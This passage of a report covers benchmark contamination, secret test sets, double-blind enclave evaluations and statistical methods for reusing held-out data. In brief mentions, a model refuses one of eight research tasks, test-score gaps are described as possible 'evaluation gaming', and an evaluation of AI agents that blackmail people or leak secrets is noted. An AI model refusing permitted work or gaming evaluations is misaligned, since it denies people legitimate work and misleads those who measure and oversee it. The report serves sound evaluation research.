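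Models trained on old text are much less capable than modern ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
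| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Some of this gap exists because the tests assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computing. The twin did better on questions of knowledge, but removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 cut the gap by about half. The two models were similar on basic language and number skills. Scanning errors also lower the old models' performance. With the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine scans of old books gave 30% of the performance of training on copies typed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

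When shown example programs in Python, talkie could write a few correct ones of its own, even though the language was invented six decades after the model's training cutoff. All of them were single lines or small changes to the examples. The best result came from changing a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. Talkie could not have seen the test in training, but its results are far below what a modern model can do.

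Other researchers have trained series of models with cutoffs a year apart. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT, with twelve versions from 2011 to 2022. A tester can put the same question to the last version with a cutoff before a result and the first with a cutoff after it. This is close to retraining a model with and without the result, except that the later version's training data also includes a year of other news. But the models in these series have at most about 4 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the intuition of a current model many times larger.

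## Writing new examples and keeping them secret

New results arrive slowly, and models trained only on old text are too weak to stand in for current ones. A tester can instead write new questions that no model has read. If the new questions are comparable to those in an existing public test, the difference between a model's two scores also estimates how much exposure to the public test has raised its score there.

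GSM1K, the newly written counterpart to GSM8K, was an early attempt at this in 2024. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, note that some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems, and that models which had memorised more of GSM8K tended to lose more. But they also compared the two sets and found evidence that they were not alike, so part of the fall may come from that difference rather than from memory of GSM8K.

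### Showing that two tests match

Haimes and colleagues wrote a matching set of questions for part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs. They call it a "retro-holdout" because they wrote it years after the original but want to use it as if the original's makers had held it back. They recommend basing each new question on an old one drawn at random. They wrote theirs without language models so that no model's tendencies could influence the questions.

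The new set then had to pass four checks:

- Difficulty: models released before TruthfulQA, which can't have read either set, should score about the same on both.
- Wording: a program trained to tell old questions from new ones should do no better than guessing.
- Similarity of content: the questions' embeddings should be about as close to one another as they would be if someone had shuffled the two sets together and divided them at random.
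- Human judgement: people who see two old questions and a new one should find the new one only about a third of the time.

If a set fails, the writers revise it and try again. One of the team's tools highlights the words that distinguished the new questions from the old ones. In the end, three old models scored within 3.3 points of each other on the two sets. The program was right 53.7% of the time, and people picked out the new question 31.3% of the time.

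The team then tested 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. For three of the models, an earlier experiment had measured how often they reproduced a hidden wrong option from TruthfulQA word for word.

| Model | Public score minus new score (points) | Hidden options reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1 | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 11.1 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 | 15% |

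The model that reproduced the most options had the smallest gap. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is a reason not to use a recall check to estimate how inflated a score is. Haimes and colleagues describe the gaps as proof of "evaluation gaming", a term that suggests intent, but accidental copies in the training data would produce the same gaps.

For some tests, it is impossible to write new questions that match the old ones. TruthfulQA dropped many questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, which made the remaining ones unusually hard for similar models. That version is no longer available, so nobody can put new questions through the same filter, and Haimes and colleagues had to leave out the questions that had been through it. Parts of their new set went online at the start of 2024, so it is reliable only for models with earlier training cutoffs.

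Passing the four checks doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard, because a check can pass simply by being too small to find a difference. One old model, Davinci-002, scored 3.3 points apart on the two sets, with a margin of error of 8 points. If each set has *n* questions and a model gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about

√(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

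If a model gets 60% right on two sets of 100 questions each, the standard error of the difference between its scores is 6.9 points, so a real difference of 10 points would often go undetected. Narrowing the 95% margin to ±5 points takes about 740 questions per set. A tester should decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless, and accept the new set only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit.

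The old models are also weak. A model that is mostly guessing may score the same on two sets even if one is harder for a strong model. Haimes and colleagues tried to raise the old models' scores by showing them solved examples and letting them choose several answers. Having people answer both sets would also be a useful check, though what is hard for people isn't always hard for models.

### Eight unpublished research tasks

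*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is meant to measure "experimental research taste", meaning how well someone chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. New questions about research results need new research, so Jaffe and Sherburn created eight machine-learning tasks from scratch and kept them private.

One published task, which wasn't used in the test, provides about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The goal is to choose the best selection of 500 million tokens. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text in all nine languages. No one has published a solution to such a task, and the best possible score is far beyond what an expert would reach.

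The model under study, called the Researcher, only describes experiments in words and interprets their results. A separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs the programs. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't do better just by being a better programmer. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor, or after 120 hours in total.

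The Coder scores each result on a validation set and a test set. The Researcher sees the validation score, but the software removes the test score from everything the Researcher receives, and another model checks the Coder's reports for leaks. This stops the Researcher from selecting on the test score.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. Each expert read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours, then worked with the same Coder and limits, without AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

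The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They first compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into a ratio to the experts.

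| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

Opus 5.5's advantage over the experts was more in speed than in quality. Its final improvement over a weak starting solution was 1.14 times theirs, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31.

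### What eight tasks can support

Opus 5.5 made six attempts at each of seven tasks, 42 in all, and refused to do an eighth. Many more attempts would hardly have narrowed the interval. Multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test. The overall figure is the geometric mean of the seven multipliers (the seventh root of their product). It would have been 3.2 if Opus 5.5's multiplier on just one task had been ten times higher, and about 1.7 if that multiplier had been ten times lower.

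Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many tasks, or around 30 instead of the original eight. Designing and building a task took about 30 hours, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average. With three experts per task, as before, the experts' attempts alone would cost about $660,000 for another 24 tasks.

The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn hold the experts' results fixed when they calculate it, although two or three other experts might have done much better or worse on a given task. They also compare the best human attempt with a model's average over six attempts, which favours the humans. And they chose tasks that one processor can handle and a program can score quickly, rather than drawing them at random from all of machine-learning research, so the interval can't account for how much the research inside a large AI company differs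 from these tasks.

The results are good evidence that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments at least as efficiently as a strong human expert on small tasks of this kind, but poor evidence that it is 2.3 times as efficient. They also don't settle the order of the top models. Overlapping intervals alone wouldn't rule out a real difference, because the models mostly faced the same tasks and their errors tend to rise and fall together. For the same reason, Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single multiplier. They estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

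A high multiplier also doesn't have to come from intuition, since a Researcher can learn from each experiment. A second study with the same tasks is closer to a test of foresight. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks and asked models to predict each one's validation score. The models saw the description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same attempt. The study divided each prediction's error by the typical change between earlier scores. On this measure, repeating the last score as the prediction gives an error of 0.608.

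The researchers also ran 24 of the experiments nine times each to measure how much the results vary by chance. They estimated from this that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The study by Bansal and colleagues had no such limit for comparison. The best models' error is about halfway between the 0.211 limit and the error from repeating the last score. Since the tasks are unpublished, memory of old contests can't explain the models' accuracy as easily as it could in the Bansal study. But the models saw related results before forecasting, so their accuracy reflects both their intuition and what they learned from those results.

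### Keeping a published test out of training data

The simplest protection for a test is a marker string, a long random code that its makers put in every file. They ask developers not to train on any document that contains the code. If a model can reproduce the code, it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. But the marker works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't protect copies of the questions that leave it out.

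Test makers can encrypt their questions without needing model developers to cooperate. They publish the questions as a scrambled file with the password next to it, so a program that collects web pages picks up only scrambled text, while a person can still open the file. This prevents accidental training on the questions, but it can't stop anyone who wants to train on them, and it fails once someone posts an unscrambled copy on a public page. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, observe that people quickly copy new tests into other collections and discussion forums, so even a test with restricted access can leak indirectly.

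One proposal is to publish questions in a form that a model can answer but not train on. When a model reads a question, it stores the results of its calculations as numbers and uses them to write the answer. Training needs the words of the question, so the test's makers would publish the stored numbers and keep the words secret. Other models store different numbers, so testers would have to translate them without changing the question's difficulty. A more basic problem is that a model that can answer a question from the stored numbers could presumably also repeat the question if asked, which would make the words public.

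The stricter option is to publish nothing and let an independent organisation run the test. This works well for models that anyone can download, because the organisation can run them on its own computers. For other models, it has to send the questions to the developer's servers as ordinary text. A contract can forbid the developer from storing them, but the organisation can't check that the developer has complied, and the developer could also break the contract by accident.

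### A test in which neither side sees the other's material

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that aims to remove this need for trust. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that usually either the testers hand over their questions or the developer hands over its model. The pilot ran the model on the questions inside a secure enclave, a computing environment where the chip encrypts the memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

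The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Both tests used PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined.

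Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the questions and the code that uses them.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other advantage.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the software changes, and the signature depends on secrets built into the chip. Each side compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects.
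4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out secret parts, but the enclave checks that these use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

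In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Hiding the answers matters because they often reveal the question.

An earlier trial, in 2024, used the same approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test itself took under two hours. But the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect.

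The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, but the testers still had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. The approved list covers functions from open-source software, but Gemini also relied on Google's own code, which would have taken too much work to rewrite. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of that code, and it accepted this limit. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint, and outsiders can't rebuild some parts of the system to confirm what was running. Trask and colleagues say an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against its users. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer.

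They acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to address them. They put the extra computing at under 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now cause most of the delay. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also ran on a single processor, but the largest models need many, and the enclave would have to connect them securely.

The enclave protects only the questions, so a model inside it could still remember the result of a published trial.

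### What secrecy costs

When a test is secret, only its writers and the people they show it to can find its mistakes, such as a wrong answer in the key. OpenAI's reviewers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. A developer also can't object if a secret test marks its model's correct answers as wrong. Al-Lawati and colleagues similarly complain that leaving private tests to a trusted third party makes independent verification harder.

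Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed every task at three stages. They also had a person try to cheat on each task and then solve it honestly. Readers can judge the format from their published example, but can't estimate how many faults the real tasks contain, because the example wasn't picked at random from the test. A tester with hundreds of questions can make that estimate possible by publishing a random sample and never using it again. If readers find faults in 5 of 50 published questions, roughly 10% of the secret ones are probably faulty too. A test of eight tasks can't spare a sample, so a few outside experts would have to inspect the tasks in confidence.

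A private test also becomes less secret with use, so it is most reliable the first time it runs on a developer's servers. The current model can't have trained on questions it is only now receiving, but the developer's next model might train on them. Other developers sometimes receive the questions too. In TasteVal, the Coder is an Anthropic model on every attempt, even when the Researcher is an OpenAI model, and it has access to the test data and the scoring program.

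Test makers can divide the questions into batches and use a new batch for each important comparison, as MLCommons could do with its reserve. The batches need to be equally hard, and the easiest way to achieve this is to write all the questions together and divide them at random. The makers of a public test can also hold back a random part of it from the start. Haimes and colleagues suggest regularly comparing models' scores on the public and private parts, and retiring the test when the gap becomes significant. If part of the original test had been held back, they would not have had to write a matching set years later.

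### Whether private tests last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICML) examined 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in how long public and private ones stayed useful. This suggests that leaks are not the main reason tests stop being useful, because private tests would otherwise last longer. The paper advises against relying on secrecy alone.

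They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart. To measure this, they compare the best score with the fifth best:

spread = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−spread²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the spread is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

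That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. They treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This turns the 500 questions of MATH-500 into about 22. If they used all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14. Akhtar and colleagues report that the usual formula changes the ranking of the benchmarks little, but that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category, out of five.

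A bigger weakness of the finding about secrecy is that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated and secrecy made no difference, there would still be a one in 16 chance that none of the four private ones were saturated. A comparison this small could miss a large benefit. It also uses scores from one point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly each benchmark became saturated.

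The index doesn't measure whether scores are inflated, either. Five models that have all mastered a subject will have scores bunched near the top, even on a secret test. If only two of the five have read a public test, their scores may move away from the others' and make the test look less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, since it can mean that models have learned the task.

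So at most, the study suggests that secrecy doesn't keep a test difficult, which nobody should expect it to do. It doesn't show that secrecy fails to protect a test from leaks. To find out why scores on a private test have risen, a tester can compare them with scores on a matching public one. Suppose last year's model scored 60% on both. If this year's model scores 85% on the public test and 65% on the private one, most of its apparent progress comes from exposure to the public questions. If it scores 85% on the public test and 84% on the private one, leaked questions explain very little of the rise. The model may have better judgement, or it may have practised on many questions of the same type, as the models trained on murder mysteries had. Repeatedly selecting models by their private scores could also have raised the private score.

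## Using the same held-out set many times

Scores can leak information about a private test even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a developer scores two versions of a model on the test and keeps the second because it got three more questions right, though the gain may be luck. After many such rounds, the score can rise well above the model's true accuracy. This is adaptive reuse, in which earlier scores on a held-out set influence what the developer tries next. A tester who tries several prompts on the same questions does the same thing on a smaller scale.

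### Picking the best of many scores

Selection inflates a score even when nobody learns anything from earlier results. Suppose 100 models answer yes-or-no questions, each with a true accuracy of 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best model will appear to score about 54%. With only 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points and the best model will appear to score about 62.5%. In general,

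expected best score ≈ true accuracy + *m* × standard error

where *m* depends only on the number of models. The table shows how many points luck adds to the best score.

| Models tried | *m* | Points added, 1,000 questions | Points added, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.1 | 16.2 |

These figures are for models whose errors are unrelated. Versions of one model usually get many of the same questions right, so luck raises the best score by less. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the points luck adds are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 models would appear to score 52% instead of 54%.

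Tests of research intuition are often small enough for repeated use to matter. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, for example, Claude Fable 5.1's score of 78% for predicting the right direction has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Someone who tried ten prompts on the same ideas and reported the best result could gain up to 3.9 points from luck, about the same as the gap between Fable 5.1 and the top model.

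Selection alone is easy to correct. The developer scores the chosen model once on new questions, and the expected score returns to 50%.

### Learning from each score

A developer who uses earlier scores to build the next attempt can do much more damage. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with an attack on a competition that reports every entry's score. The attacker knows nothing about the subject:

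1. Write many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On 1,000 questions, 100 random lists produce a final entry that scores about 57%, compared with 54% for picking the best list. With 1,000 lists, the final entry scores about 71%, compared with 55%. On new questions, the final entry would be right half the time.

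For *k* attempts on *n* questions, the error from picking the best of a fixed set grows roughly as √(log *k* ÷ *n*), while the error from this attack grows as √(*k* ÷ *n*). Because log *k* grows slowly, a test stays reliable for far more attempts of the first kind than of the second.

Few developers would submit random answers, but ordinary work can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst predicting a label from 10,000 measurements, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. She takes the apparently careful step of checking every measurement on the held-out set, keeps those that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combines the 500 strongest into one predictor. The researchers had generated the labels at random, so no predictor could be right more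 than 50% of the time on new data. Hers was right over 63% of the time on the held-out set.

Her mistake was to use the held-out set both to choose the measurements and to score the result. Someone developing a prompt for judging research results can make the same mistake by keeping every instruction that raises the score on the held-out questions, then reporting the combined prompt's score on those same questions.

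### Why vaguer answers are safer

The harm depends on how much each reply reveals. Suppose a tester reports only whether a model passed. After ten such replies, the developer can have received at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of feedback, and so can have arrived at no more than 1,024 different next models. On 1,000 questions, the chance that any one model chosen in advance scores 10 or more points above its true accuracy is at most

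exp(−2 × 0.1² × 1,000) ≈ 2 in a billion

Multiplying by 1,024 gives about 2 in a million, so the eleventh model's score can still be trusted to within 10 points. An exact score can take 1,001 values, so ten exact scores can form about 10³⁰ sequences, and the same argument gives no protection. Dwork and colleagues use this reasoning in one of their methods. Their better-known method and Blum and Hardt's method both reveal exact information only when necessary.

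### The reusable holdout

The method of Dwork and colleagues stands between the developer and the held-out set. It needs a second set of similar examples that the developer may use freely, which they call the training set. For a language model, this could be a set of open practice questions. The tester also chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget, and then handles each request like this:

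1. Compute the model's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some noise, report the training score.
3. If they differ by more, report the held-out score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

When the two scores agree, the developer learns only that they agree. When they differ, the noise hides how much any single held-out example contributed. Adding noise for this purpose comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics while revealing little about any individual.

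The guarantee covers *m* requests, however cleverly the developer chooses them. With a probability of at least 1 − β, every answer that the method gives before its budget *B* runs out is within τ of the true value, provided that the number of held-out examples *n* satisfies

*n* ≥ *C* × (ln(*m* ÷ β) ÷ τ²) × min(*B*, √(*B* × ln(ln(*m* ÷ β) ÷ τ)))

Here *C* is a constant. The number of requests can be very large because it appears only inside a logarithm. The main limit is how often the developer overfits, meaning that a model scores noticeably better on the training set than its true performance. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out examples.

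In the experiment with random labels, the method's accuracy estimates were within 4 points of the true value. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good predictor, so the method prevented false discoveries without hiding the true ones.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method for competitions, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. The organiser chooses a margin, η, and does the following with each entry:

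1. Score the entry on the held-out set.
2. If it beats the published best score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A participant who makes a tiny improvement sees no change, and so can't tell which tiny changes suited the test. For a well-chosen margin, with high probability,

error of the published best score ≤ *C* × (log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3)

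The error is the distance between the published score and the true accuracy of the best entry so far. The bound holds whatever strategy the participants use. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below about √(log *k* ÷ *n*), even if all the entries are fixed in advance.

A second version of the Ladder calculates the margin from the data. It takes the difference between the new entry and the current best on each question, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions. If two models differ on 10% of 1,000 questions, the margin is about 1 percentage point. Blum and Hardt tested this version against their own attack, using a leaderboard of 4,000 answers. Its scores stayed close to the true ones, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores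 drifted far from them. They also ran it on 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, and it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That contest showed little overfitting to begin with, so the Kaggle result shows only that the Ladder does no harm.

### Why few leaderboards use these methods

The guarantees are weak for tests of ordinary size. To answer 100 requests to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, a tester would need about 55 million held-out examples under the explicit version of Dwork and colleagues' formula. The researchers say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 examples and looser settings. But a tester who uses looser settings is relying on the experiment rather than the proof. The Ladder's theorem is also weak at this scale. For 100 entries on 1,000 questions,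 it guarantees only that the published best score is within about 33 points of the true score.

The Ladder also withholds exact scores that many readers want. For example, someone choosing a cheap model wants its exact score even if a more expensive model did better. An organiser can run a separate Ladder for each developer, but a developer could then open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

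Both methods also require one organisation to control every use of the test, but most benchmarks for language models are public files that developers can run as often as they like. Neither method helps if the questions reach the developer, so keeping them secret still matters.

### A new test set for ImageNet

Another reason to do without these methods is that ordinary reuse has often done less harm than the theory allows. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet. Researchers had spent almost a decade improving their programs on the same test pictures when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took 10,000 photos from the same website and period as the originals and had paid workers check them under the same instructions. They used a similar process to build a test set of 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10, a collection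 of small pictures.

All the programs were less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but their ranking hardly changed. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

| Program | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
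| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The researchers divide the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + difference in difficulty + chance

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reuse has inflated the old score. Chance accounts for about 1 point at most. To separate the other two, the researchers compared programs from different years. Later programs came out of more rounds of tuning on the same pictures, so if tuning had inflated the scores, later programs should have lost more on the new pictures. They lost less. On ImageNet, the scores closely followed the line

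new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

so each point gained on the old pictures was worth 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69. The progress was therefore real, and the new pictures were probably harder.

Recht and colleagues showed that small choices in building a test can change its difficulty this much. When they used only the pictures that the most workers had recognised, the programs scored about 2 points higher than on the old set. But this doesn't fully explain the 11-to-14-point drop, because workers had recognised the pictures in the set that produced it slightly more often than the originals (73% of the time, compared with 71%). The researchers also point out that reuse might have inflated every program's score by the same amount, without changing their ranking. Ruling this out would require a second test set drawn at random from the original collection, and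 nobody had kept one.

Kaggle contests come closer to that design. Kaggle divides each test set in two, shows scores on one part during the contest, and uses the other part for the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Both parts come from the same test set, so this evidence is harder to explain away than the ImageNet result.

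Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse may do so little harm because people unknowingly follow the Ladder when they look at a test only to see whether their latest program clearly beats the previous best. Recht and colleagues add that researchers try only a narrow range of programs and these often fail on the same pictures. This overlap shrinks the factor √(1 − ρ), so chance inflates the best score less.

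### Private trial runs on Chatbot Arena

Some developers have hidden most of their attempts on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models. Visitors to its website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

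Chatbot Arena's questions change every day, so there is no fixed set to overfit. But votes are noisy, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result on any test. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is consistent with chance. With margins this wide, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 21 points too high.

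The researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. It is unclear how much of this gap is luck. The gap is misleading only to the extent that it is due to luck, because a developer who picks a version that really is better has improved the product, at least by the standard of Arena voters. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their two figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, can't both be right.

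Private testing also gives a company more data, because each version it enters collects more of the visitors' questions. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a similar test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This looks like the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found with reworded test questions.

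Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and let each company test no more than about three versions at once.

These findings fit with the ImageNet results. ImageNet programs improved over a decade by far more than luck could add to their scores, so the long-run ranking held. The order changed only at the top, where scores were within half a point of each other. On Chatbot Arena, the leading models are so close that a lucky draw can move one past several others. Small tests of intuition are more like Chatbot Arena, since they often compare a few strong models on a few hundred questions or fewer.

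### Hardt's view in 2026

Moritz Hardt helped develop both the reusable holdout and the Ladder, and took part in the Kaggle study. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

Researchers shared their test sets freely and competed on them for years, and this drove the field forward (Hardt, 2025, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*). In theory, a test set should be kept private and rarely used, so this much reuse should have ruined them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* acknowledges that nobody fully understands why the rankings stayed reliable.

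Hardt no longer assumes that rankings of language models are reliable. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a 2026 paper, he and two co-authors observe that benchmarks often rank the same models differently even when they are meant to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same practice for a test before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but a test of research intuition would then measure how well a model judges cases after practice, rather than how well it could judge them before.

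### Keeping a record of every use

Most testers can't use the formal methods, but they can make reuse visible. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is a good example. It tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure. It compared 15 ways of making the predictions across 12 models and nine evaluations, so some combinations would look good by luck.

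The researchers therefore divided the material for eight of the evaluations in advance, using one part to choose the prompts and settings and freezing the rest as a test. Three of these evaluations draw on the same school and university subjects, so the researchers put each subject on the same side of the split in all three. They wrote down their main claims and what would count as support for them, then scored the test part once.

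The frozen test proved useful because a pattern in the development data disappeared in the test data. On two evaluations in particular, models had seemed to know their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also report that three results differed from the predictions they had written down in advance. They label one analysis descriptive because they added it after seeing the test results.

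The ninth evaluation, about AI agents that blackmail people or leak secrets, had no development part, and the researchers applied settings from the other eight. They admit in a footnote that they had already run early versions of some questions on these scenarios in a pilot in June 2026. They say they based no choices on the pilot, but that the evaluation "is not virgin". They tested their pre-registered claims only on the other eight, so a reader who distrusts the ninth can ignore it without losing the main results.

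A frozen split protects against researchers' choices but not against what the models have read, so testers still need the checks for exposure.

Anyone who keeps a held-out set can follow similar rules:

- Fix the split in writing before scoring any model. The document should list the items on each side, the prompt, the measure of success and the claims to be tested. If the questions are secret, the tester can publish a fingerprint of the file, which proves later that nobody has changed it.
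- Log every use of the held-out set, with the date, the model, the prompt, the score, who saw the score and what they changed afterwards. Failed and abandoned runs count too. The number of attempts lets a reader estimate how much luck may have added.
- Disclose pilots, including those that seemed not to matter. People can remember which questions a model found hard, and this can influence later choices without their noticing.
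- Decide in advance when to retire the set, for example after a certain number of uses, or when scores on it pull clearly ahead of scores on a fresh batch.

A retired set is still useful for development. Testers can try out prompts on it as often as they like, as long as they take the final score from questions they haven't used.

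## Tests that generate or choose examples as they run

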